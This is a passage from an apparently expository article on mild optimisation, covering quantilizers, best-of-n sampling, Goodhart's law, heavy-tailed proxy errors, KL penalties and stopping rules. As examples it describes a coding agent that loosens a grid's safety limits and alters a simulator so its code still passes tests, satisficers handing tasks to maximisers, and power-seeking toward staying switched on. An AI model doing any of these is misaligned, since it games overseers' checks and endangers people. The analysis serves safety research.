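| Quantilize, q = 5% | 2% | 60.8 | 20 | 40.8 |
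| Quantilize, q = 1% | 10% | 64.0 | 100 | −36.0 |
| Maximise the score | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the managers' result. With q at 1 percent, the hospital would do better to copy its managers. The cost limit still holds, but it allows an expected cost up to 100 times the managers', which can be large even if theirs is small.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

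Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score on the proxy objective among all procedures whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost, whatever the hidden costs are.

The proof uses the case where the whole hidden cost falls on a single action. A procedure that took this action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution would exceed the cost limit. Since the cost could fall on any action, no action a may have a probability above D(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under this constraint by giving the top action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 100 percent.

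The theorem assumes complete ignorance about which outcomes are harmful. *Mild optimization*, an article on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, explains this with an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as the base distribution remains acceptable on average. A quantilizer spreads its choices so that the adversary gains little by making any single outcome bad.

Randomising has no advantage for someone who can put probabilities on the hidden costs, because the average of several options can't be higher than the best of them. A manager who thinks that weekend clinics are harmless should open them every time, for a value of 60 instead of about 40. But a manager who knows only that the average hidden cost is at most 1 has to consider that the clinics might account for all of it, in which case their hidden cost would be 1/0.049, or about 20.4, each time they open. Always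 opening clinics then guarantees 39.6, while quantilizing at 5 percent guarantees 40.8, an improvement of only 1.2. A quantilizer is thus closer to Wald's maximin rule than to expected utility.

### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

The cost limit depends on the assumption that an action can be worse than its score but never better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this assumption and treats an action's true value as its score plus a hidden part, which can be positive or negative. He assumes the hidden part averages at least −k when people demonstrate the task. This means a teacher may leave something important out of the instructions, but must then show it by example.

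If the hidden part is never more than c, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

average score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q.

With k at 1, c at 0 and q at 10 percent, the hospital's guarantee is the 40.4 in the table. If some actions might have a hidden benefit of up to 10, the guarantee falls to 50.4 − 10 − 90 = −49.6, while copying the managers still guarantees about 16. The managers' record may look acceptable only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden costs, and a quantilizer may keep the costs while dropping the actions that brought the benefits.

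Carey's results show which procedure gives the best guarantee in each case.

| Possible hidden effects | Procedure with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a known ceiling, costs do not | Quantilizing |
| Costs have a known ceiling, benefits do not | Maximising the score or copying people, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a ceiling | Copying people |

If no action at the hospital could do hidden harm of more than 30, maximising the score would guarantee 70, and restraint would be a waste. An irreversible disaster fits the first row of the table only if people can also rule out very large hidden benefits.

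Even then, the best q depends on k. With no hidden benefits in the hospital example, a q of 5 percent gives the best guarantee if k is 1, and a q of 20 percent does if k is 2. If k is above about 7, the hospital should copy its managers. Choosing q therefore requires a good estimate of how much harm ordinary behaviour does, and someone who underestimates that harm will select too strongly.

Carey also warned against the common compromise of adding a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the score and then taking the action with the highest total. This method still picks a single action. In a continuous range of actions, each has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how much hidden harm the chosen action could do.

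He tested quantilizers in three simple computer games in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to cross a hill, but its score depended on how far to the right it stayed. In another, a hopping figure scored by leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The system trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games and did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers did better, but the hopping game was the only one in which a quantilizer clearly beat a system that copied human players, and that was with q at 1 percent. In the other two, quantilizing was somewhat worse than copying. The theory's guarantee applied only to pinball, so these results are weak support for the theory. The programs had also learned from samples of human play, and only approximated a true quantilizer.

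### Taking the best of n samples

A true quantilizer needs the whole base distribution. A simpler method, which computer scientists call best-of-n, is to draw n options from that distribution, score them and take the highest. People often use it with language models, generating several answers and keeping the one that a scoring program rates highest. Since each option has n chances to be drawn, its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability in the base distribution. The expected hidden cost of best-of-n therefore has the same upper limit as that of a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

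When all errors were normal and equally large, examining 1,000 options instead of 10 doubled the true value of the winner. A few harmful options can reverse this. Suppose that true values and errors are both standard normal, except that one option in 1,000 gets the top score and is truly worth −100. With m(n) as the average of the highest of n standard normal numbers, the expected true value is

0.999ⁿ × m(n)/√2 − 100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

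| n | Chance that best-of-n picks a harmful option | Expected value, best-of-n | Expected value, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −7.9 | −8.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −62 | −100 |

Best-of-n gives its best result at about n = 4. Beyond that, each extra draw adds less to the ordinary value of the winner, while the chance of a harmful option keeps rising almost in proportion to n. The scores keep improving up to n = 1,000, so someone tracking only the scores would miss the decline.

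At moderate settings the quantilizer does better because it always picks from the top fraction, whereas a best-of-4 draw sometimes contains nothing good. With strong selection the quantilizer does worse because the options in its top thousandth are all harmful.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking* gives a general condition for the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the fact that the winner's percentile in the score ranking, u, has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. If r(u) is the average true value of options at that percentile, the peak occurs where

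∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for percentiles above e^(−1/n), which is about the 78th percentile when n is 4. A larger n shifts weight from options below that point to options above it, so it helps only while the options above are better on balance. Using the formula requires knowing the true value of options at every level of the ranking, including the rare ones at the top.

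How strongly one can safely select depends on how common the harmful options are and how well they score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyzes both factors together for answers that pass a faulty safety check. If harmful options were twice as common in the example above, no value of n would bring the expected result above zero. If they were equally common but had ordinary scores, they would still make up 0.1 percent of the winners, and the expected result of a best-of-1,000 draw would be 2.19.

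*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike typical ones. This should work if the harmful answers look unusual and the good ones don't. In the example, someone who knew to discard the top 0.1 percent could choose at random from the rest of the top tenth and expect 1.24, compared with the quantilizer's 0.23. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to this person because they know where the harmful answers are.

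### How risk builds up over many decisions

A limit that looks safe for one decision may not be safe for thousands. Suppose that people acting normally cause an irreversible accident once in a million decisions. With q at 1 percent, the risk could be as high as one in 10,000 per decision. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 of them could be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

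| Number of decisions | Copying people | Quantilizing, q = 10% (at most) | Quantilizing, q = 1% (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the harm were repairable, the hospital or company could expect at most one accident in 10,000 decisions at q = 1 percent, and might accept that. If the harm is irreversible, the first accident also prevents whatever later decisions would have achieved.

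To keep the total risk below a chosen level, q must be at least the number of decisions times the base risk, divided by that level. For 10,000 decisions with a base risk of 0.000001 each, keeping the total risk below 10 percent requires a q of at least 10,000 × 0.000001 / 0.1, or 10 percent. Keeping it below 1 percent would require a q of 100 percent, which leaves no room for selection. These risk levels are upper limits, and the actual risk may be much lower if high-scoring actions are no more dangerous than others.

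### Quantilizing whole plans

The calculation above assumes that each decision adds its own separate risk, but some disasters result only from a combination of decisions. Suppose that the operators of a reservoir release the maximum amount of water on one day in ten, at random, and that the dam fails if they do so ten days in a row. Under their usual behaviour, the chance of this in any given ten days is one in 10 billion. But if maximum release has the highest score, a quantilizer that chooses separately each day with q at 10 percent will release the maximum every day, and the dam will certainly fail. Maximum release on any one day becomes only ten times as likely, which is within the quantilizer's limit, but the ten-day sequence becomes 10 billion times as likely.

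Treating an entire ten-day plan as a single action avoids this. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans and picks from the top 10 percent makes any plan at most 10 times as likely, so the dam's chance of failing is at most one in a billion.

This protection reduces how much the quantilizer can gain. Suppose there are two decisions, each scored between 0 and 1, and people's usual scores are spread evenly over that range.

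| Procedure | Average total score | Chance that both scores are in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Copy people | 1.00 | 1% |
| Quantilize whole plans, q = 10% | 1.70 | 10% |
| Quantilize each decision, q = 10% | 1.90 | 100% |

The difference grows with the number of decisions, because a whole-plan quantilizer has to spread the same amount of selection over all of them. Choosing separately for each decision gives higher scores for about the same limit on total risk if accidents are independent, but otherwise only the whole-plan limit holds. MIRI reported Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games.

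Ranking whole plans also soon becomes impractical, since ten options a day for ten days make 10 billion plans. A compromise is to assume that harm depends on the states a system passes through, and limit how much more often it enters each state than it would under people's usual behaviour. At the reservoir, the state would include the number of consecutive days of maximum release, so the limit would apply to reaching a tenth day. If there are finitely many states, a computer can find the best policy of this kind in reasonable time. Designers must still include everything relevant in the state. If they record only today's water level, the planner can't distinguish the tenth day of maximum release from the first.

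### Finding a safe base distribution

All these limits are multiples of the harm in the base distribution. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that is safe to sample from many times. The natural substitute is to train a model on records of human behaviour and ask it what a good person would do, but the model might imitate someone who mistakenly thinks they are good.

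Asking a model to imitate an exceptionally capable person makes its answers more useful but also more dangerous, because capable people can do more harm. Lowering q brings up even rarer answers, one of which might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that the right comparison is with systems that maximise outright. Both can be right, because quantilizing can't make a model safer than it already was but may still be safer than unlimited selection.

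The base distribution also has to make good plans reasonably likely. If a person would think of a workable plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to choose it reliably. The limit on its harm is then a billion times the harm from ordinary behaviour, which rules out almost nothing. Quantilizers are therefore best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well, where a plan in the top tenth or hundredth is good enough.

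A base distribution that gives every outcome the same probability would not solve the problem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it links to power-seeking. Suppose that 99 of 100 equally likely outcomes require a system to stay switched on. A quantilizer with q at 10 percent picks from the ten with the highest scores, and at least nine of those require it to stay on, whatever the score measures. Quantilizers offer protection because people rarely do dangerous things, and a uniform distribution does not include that information.

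Ordinary actions can also have large effects that cancel out on average. A delayed train may lead one couple to meet and another to part, so the effects of many delays may average zero even though each delay has a large effect. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half have an effect of −1,000. Copying people has an average hidden effect of zero. But in the worst case, a quantilizer's top tenth comes entirely from the harmful half, so its average hidden effect is −1,000. MIRI also mentions this weakness. Probably few high-scoring actions would fall in the harmful half by chance, but the guarantee is meant to hold without assuming this.

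LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey's games and the widespread use of best-of-n show that people can build approximations to it. What they lack is evidence that a particular base distribution is safe enough, given how much q allows its expected harm to be multiplied.

### A quantilizer as an optimiser with few bits

Critics have also argued that a quantilizer amounts to an optimiser with a limited output. Suppose someone draws 1,024 plans from the base distribution and numbers them. On average, one of these plans is in the top 1/1,024 of the distribution. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 1,024 plans, so an optimiser limited to ten bits of output can do about as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. In general, the corresponding limit is log₂(1/q) bits.

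| q | Bits of selection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 19.9 |

The critics add that researchers already doubted whether restricting an AI's output would make it safe, because a short message can set off something dangerous. If using a quantilizer is equivalent to restricting output, it deserves the same doubt.

The equivalence correctly describes the amount of selection, but how dangerous ten bits of selection are depends on the list. If the list contains 1,024 things that a hospital manager might do, the worst is probably something a manager would occasionally do anyway, whereas a list of short computer programs might include one that starts a powerful optimiser. The critics' proof assumes a set of strategies in which short descriptions can specify almost any plan, and a base distribution of human actions need not have this property. The objection therefore refutes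 the idea that a small q is safe in itself, but not Taylor's claim about costs relative to a safe base.

Quantilizers also use computing power inefficiently. Jermyn notes that finding an action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples, so a thousand samples give only about ten bits of optimization. He suspects that developers would get more from the same computing power by training a larger model. The next step from a hard cut-off is to limit the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen distribution departs from the base distribution on average.

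### Satisficers that hand the task to a maximiser

A quantilizer gives a kind of protection that satisficing lacks, although it resembles a satisficer in accepting any action that is good enough. An example on LessWrong is an AI tasked with painting a car pink. Its designers might give it a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, hoping that it will stop after painting one. A maximiser with this utility function still prefers a 99.99 percent chance of success to a 99.9 percent chance, so it might paint more cars, or use up enormous resources, in case the first car somehow failed to count.

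A satisficer would accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. It could paint the car and stop, but it could also choose any extreme plan that a maximiser might choose, because those plans meet the threshold too. For example, it could build a maximiser and give it the job. The forum article describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer can approve of its own way of choosing but can equally approve of replacing it.

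A quantilizer would hand the task to optimising software at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If people would do so once in a million times, a quantilizer with q at 1 percent would do so at most once in 10,000. MIRI says that maximising is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. The protection weakens as people hand more work to optimising software. If they do so for one task in 50, the limit at q = 1 percent is 200 percent, which has no effect.

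### Mild optimisation

Mild optimisation is the broader aim of getting an AI to complete a task without taking extreme measures for tiny improvements. It differs from limiting the AI's impact, because a system told to minimise its side effects might still take extreme measures to remove the last trace of them, and would then exploit any flaw in how its designers measured side effects. A mild system told to paint a car pink would stop once the car was pink and the side effects were small.

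The LessWrong article describes quantilizing as progress towards this aim because it offers some resistance to self-replacement. But according to the article, it is probably not exactly what people want. A quantilizer will tend to steer away from a good long-term future if that future is very unlikely on present trends, for the same reason that it avoids unlikely disasters. It is still an open problem to find a way of choosing that stays mild, can be made more or less mild, and works with limited computing power.

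### Agents with aspirations

In a project called SatisfIA, Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents without a utility function, because they doubt that anyone can write down one that would be safe to maximise. Each agent instead has an aspiration, a constraint on the results such as delivering ten boxes on average. Before each step, it uses a model of the world to work out which results would still be possible after each action. It then compares the suitable actions by general safety criteria, such as how much they would change the surroundings, and picks at random among those that look safe. If it has good or bad luck, it adjusts the aspiration for the remaining steps.

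Suppose an agent's aspiration is to deliver exactly ten boxes. One action would leave it able to deliver between 0 and 8, another between 5 and 15, and a third between 9 and 1,000. The first can't meet the aspiration. A satisficer that wanted at least ten would accept the third action and might go on to deliver 1,000, because its standard has no upper limit. An aspiration of exactly ten rules out delivering 1,000, and the safety criteria would probably favour the second action, which keeps the agent away from extreme results.

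The average alone gives little protection, since a 1 percent chance of delivering 1,000 boxes and a 99 percent chance of delivering none also averages ten. Much of the safety therefore has to come from the other criteria, which the agent can also get wrong. These agents rely on an accurate model of the world and on safety criteria that cover the important dangers, whereas quantilizers rely on a safe base distribution.

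In spring 2024 the project was still exploratory, with simulations in simple environments and no firm conclusions. Its members assumed that the agent already had a good model, and left learning for later. They also wanted people to write the decision rule directly into the program, because a rule that emerged from training might turn out to maximise. Even with a hard-coded rule, the agent might get another system to maximise instead. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledged that they might need a further rule against causing others to maximise, but had not yet tried to design one.

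## Mathematical results on how much optimisation a flawed objective can bear

Limits on optimisation are pointless if the proxy objective is never far wrong. Suppose that a proxy M differs from the true goal G by at most e on every available option. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the one that is truly best. Then

G(a) ≥ M(a) − e ≥ M(b) − e ≥ G(b) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because a has the highest score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2e. If a ministry's project scores are never wrong by more than 3 million, the top-scoring project is worth at most 6 million less than the best one. Slack only weakens this guarantee, because a ministry that accepts a project scoring 5 million below the top could end up with one worth 11 million less than the best.

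The limit on error has to hold for every option, including those nobody has examined. If 999 of 1,000 scores are exactly right and the other is 100 million too high, the average error is only 0.1 million, but a maximiser may well choose the overrated option. The case for restraint therefore depends on errors being larger among the options that strong optimisation finds.

### Four ways a measure can fail

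In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. Goodhart's law generalises this to say that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people optimise the measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four forms of the law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

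In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score on the measure also selects for whatever separates the measure from the goal, such as luck. A hospital that ranks its clinics by last month's waiting lists will put some at the top because they were lucky. This is the optimizer's curse again, and when the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, stronger selection still finds better options.

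Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a measure and the goal changes at extreme values. A shorter waiting list usually means faster treatment, but an empty one may mean the clinic is turning patients away. Limits on optimisation are most useful against this kind of failure because they keep the choice within the range where the measure works.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long. Training it on a measure that rewards length produces longer answers that are no better. Optimising the measure less saves some wasted effort, but a better measure would help more.

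In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure, as when clinic managers move patients to a list that nobody counts. The optimisation may also create the adversary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine an AI that creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look profitable and harmless but would destroy the world to make even more money. They warn that any search over a rich enough set of possibilities could create such a sub-agent by accident.

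### Why the tails matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. They examine what happens to the goal as one selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by the measure. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. Such values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than under a normal curve, where they become rare very quickly.

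The earlier example in which true values and errors were both standard normal is thin-tailed.

| Options selected by the measure | Average true value | Correlation between measure and goal among them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top one in a million | 3.50 | 0.19 |

The correlation falls because the selected options have similar scores, so the error accounts for most of the differences between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation eventually reaches zero, though extremely slowly. But the average true value keeps rising, as before, so someone who stopped because of the weak correlation would stop too soon. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

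They also allow the normal errors to depend on the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This grows with m whenever the goal varies more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so selecting harder makes the result worse. But the measure and the goal would then move in opposite directions over the whole range, and ordinary data should reveal this before anyone adopts the measure.

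Heavy tails are harder to spot. Suppose half the applications to a research fund would succeed, with a true value of 1, and half would fail, with a true value of 0. The fund scores each application as its true value plus an independent error. The error is always at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds a larger number x is (0.1/x)³.

| Score required | Applications that pass | Share of those that would succeed |
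|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 240 | 96% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,800 | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 85,000 | 66% |
| 11 | 1 in 1.1 million | 57% |

To score 11, a good application needs an error of 10 and a bad one needs an error of 11. The fund's errors follow a power law, which makes these two errors almost equally likely, so the score hardly distinguishes good applications from bad ones. If the errors had the same average size but followed an exponential distribution, each extra unit would make an error about 786 times less likely, and the success rate would stay at 99.9 percent for every required score of 1 or more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the required score rises, the average value of the goal levels off with exponential errors, but with power-law errors it rises and then falls back to where it started.

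For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. This gives 48 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. The fund's correlation is 0.985, so by this rule it should select at least the top 17 percent. But it could select one application in 240 and still have a success rate of 96 percent. The rule roughly estimates where further selection stops helping and doesn't show where it becomes dangerous.

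A heavy-tailed error in the measure does little harm if the goal has an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between the measure and the goal then approaches 1 among the top options. If a few charities do thousands of times more good than the rest, and errors of that size are much rarer, a donor should keep searching for the charity with the highest estimated benefit.

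### When errors favour bad options

Even with extreme selection, the fund did no worse than if it had picked applications at random. This is true whenever the error is independent of an option's true value, because an option with a higher true value then has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold. Independent errors can remove all the benefit of optimisation, but the average result can be worse than random selection only if the errors favour bad options.

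El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case. The measure's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure seems equally reliable everywhere. But worse options have errors with heavier tails, so the highest scores come mostly from very bad options. As selection gets stronger, the selected options' average value on the goal falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder example in which the true value averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and worse options tend to have larger errors. If the overall chance of an error above x is 1/x², options scoring above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail. However, scores above 100 are also 100 times rarer in the second case. Selecting the top one in a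 million options gives an average true value of about 0.000001 in both cases, so the difference comes from comparing them at the same score threshold instead of the same strength of selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The measure underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 settings of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that the option with the highest measure can be far from the best even when the overall correlation is good.

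### Penalising departures from ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer limits optimisation with a hard cut-off. The KL penalty is a smoother method. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, s(a) its score and P(a) its new probability. One chooses P to maximise

λ Σ P(a)s(a) − Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the base distribution, and λ is the optimisation pressure. To find the best P, let

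P*(a) = D(a)e^(λs(a))/Z, where Z = Σ D(a)e^(λs(a)).

Substituting this into the first expression gives ln Z − Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/P*(a)). The sum is the KL divergence of P from P*, which is never negative and is zero only when P = P*. The best choice is therefore P*, which multiplies each base probability by e^(λs(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the earlier hospital example, where striking patients off had the highest score but a large hidden cost, the KL penalty gives these results:

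| Pressure λ | Chance of striking patients off | Average score | Average hidden cost | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 17.0 | 1 | 16.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 22.7 | 5.0 | 17.7 |
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 36.9 | 41.7 | −4.8 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 71.7 | 422 | −351 |

A small amount of optimisation pressure, λ, raises the true value by about λ times the covariance between score and true value under ordinary behaviour. In the hospital example this covariance is about 133, so a pressure of 0.01 should add about 1.3, and it actually adds 1.2. The approximation holds only when λ is very small. At a pressure of 0.05, the result is already worse than copying the managers.

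The quantilizer did much better, with a true value of about 40 when q was 10 percent. Although it moved further from the managers' behaviour (1.75 nats, compared with 0.58 for the KL penalty at a pressure of 0.05), it made striking patients off only 10 times as likely, while the KL penalty made it 42 times as likely. Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when one rare action becomes much more likely. A limit of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million action to reach a probability of about 9.5 percent. A quantilizer held to the same limit has a q of about 37 percent and could raise that probability to only 2.7 in a million.

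Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use the same kind of trade-off to describe people with limited ability to calculate. Using the mathematics of free energy from physics, they model a decision-maker who weighs utility against the effort of processing information. Departing from habit takes effort because the decision-maker must first find a better action. When computing takes no effort, λ is infinite and the decision-maker maximises expected utility. When it takes a lot of effort, λ is small and the decision-maker mostly keeps to habit.

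Simon's satisficers held back because they could not search without limit, and *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) starts from a similar constraint. More computing power would therefore raise λ, and the hospital would strike off more patients. A designer who wants protection against a flawed score has to keep λ low even when computing power is plentiful.

### How heavy tails defeat the penalty

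In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns to write answers that score highly on a reward model, a second model that predicts people's preferences. AI developers add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the one they started with. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether the penalty works depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution.

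Suppose that under ordinary behaviour the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, so the average score is 1.5. If a system behaved normally 99.9 percent of the time and chose an option with a score above a million the rest of the time, its average score would rise above 1,000, but its KL divergence from ordinary behaviour would be only about 0.03 nats. If the chance of a score above x were e^(−x) instead, the same strategy would have a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how rare the chosen options are, and the chance of a score above a million is one in 10¹⁸ in the first case and one in e^1,000,000 in the second.

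With a heavy enough tail, the system can raise its score without limit for almost no penalty, and keeping λ small doesn't prevent this. If the huge scores are errors, the true goal hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, by which they mean only that the system does no better than the model the developers started with. The outcome could be much worse if an error is irreversible, because the system in the example picks an extreme option once in every thousand choices, and a single such choice may be enough to cause lasting harm.

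Kwa and colleagues show that when the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the true result as good as one likes. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is evidence against the danger in those models. But they warn that heavy tails are common elsewhere and that future sources of reward might have them.

### When to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that learn by trial and error to collect reward. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and any reward rises fastest in one direction. They explain Goodhart's law by the angle between the proxy's direction and the true goal's.

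A simple example is a pupil with ten hours to revise for an exam, who spends x hours on exam technique and y on understanding the subject. The exam score is 2x + y, while the amount learned is x + 2y. A pupil who follows the gradient of the score spends two hours on technique for every hour on understanding. Score and learning both rise until the hours run out, at 6.7 hours of technique and 3.3 of understanding, when the score is 16.7 and learning is 13.3. After that, the pupil can raise the score only by moving hours from understanding to technique. With all ten hours on technique, the score reaches 20 and learning falls to 10.

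The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. It stops the system when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. For the pupil, the steepest gain is √5, or about 2.24. If θ is set to the true angle of about 37 degrees, whose sine is 0.6, the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24 = 1.34. The score gains 2.24 per unit of movement until the hours run out and 0.71 after that, so the rule stops the pupil when the hours run out, which is the right moment. When gains diminish along the path, as they do here, the rule picks the stopping point on that path with the best guarantee across all goals within angle θ of the proxy.

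The pupil can do worse by estimating the angle too low or too high. If the pupil thought the angle was at most 15 degrees, the limit would be 0.58, and the pupil would continue to the worst outcome on the path. If the true goal were instead 3x + 2y, it would be only 7 degrees from the score. Spending all ten hours on technique would then raise the true result from 26.7 to 30, and a pupil who allowed for 37 degrees would miss that gain. Stopping also doesn't correct the direction of the pupil's effort. In the original example, ten hours on understanding would have produced 20 units of learning instead of 13.3.

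Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks, producing 30,400 results. Optimising the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3 percent of the experiments. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but its average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 percent, depending on the type and size of world. In the other experiments there was no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward.

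The researchers had created the true rewards themselves, so they could calculate the angle. A developer would have to estimate it, perhaps from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of a few policies. If the estimate is too low, the rule may be no better than unrestricted optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues think the method is best suited to cases where it is essential to avoid a fall in the true reward. Cases where errors are irreversible fit that description, but the developer still needs to know how wrong the proxy could be, just as they need to know e to use the 2e bound.

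### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a very capable system needs an enormous amount of information about what people want before it can safely maximise anything. They compare such a system with two baselines, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst −1.

Contemporary value is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or of what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. Primordial value is the best average result from maximising a goal unrelated to what people want, with full knowledge of how the world works. A superintelligent robot with such a goal might make the world uninhabitable. Marklund and colleagues assume that primordial value is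 close to zero and contemporary value well above it. They choose a threshold between the two and call any result below it catastrophic.

They give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

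Their theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true goal if the system is to stay above the threshold. Let v be the threshold and let b be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the greatest attainability of any outcome, meaning the chance that an agent with full knowledge could bring it about, averaged over the worlds it might be in. Then

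bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))].

The part in square brackets is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for alternatives. If each safe outcome is possible in only one in a million cases, a designer needs to list about a million of them to be reasonably sure that one will be possible.

When v is 0.5 and b is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

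| Greatest attainability | Minimum information, b = 0.001 | Minimum information, b = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel, which is not prohibitive. Conveying that much is harder if the designer does it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, as people do when they train reward models. Each choice conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need to make at least 4 million choices. These figures are minimums, and a proxy with enough information could still be unsafe.

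Marklund and colleagues reach a much more alarming conclusion, suggesting that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracketed term depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reach a terabyte only if about one outcome in 2^(16 trillion) were safe.

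Safe outcomes might be that rare if an outcome can be any string of data, since nearly all such strings are gibberish. But the theorem then depends heavily on its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. Real instructions break this assumption because a single sentence can rule out a vast number of outcomes, as when an engineer writes that the voltage must stay within 5 percent of its target.

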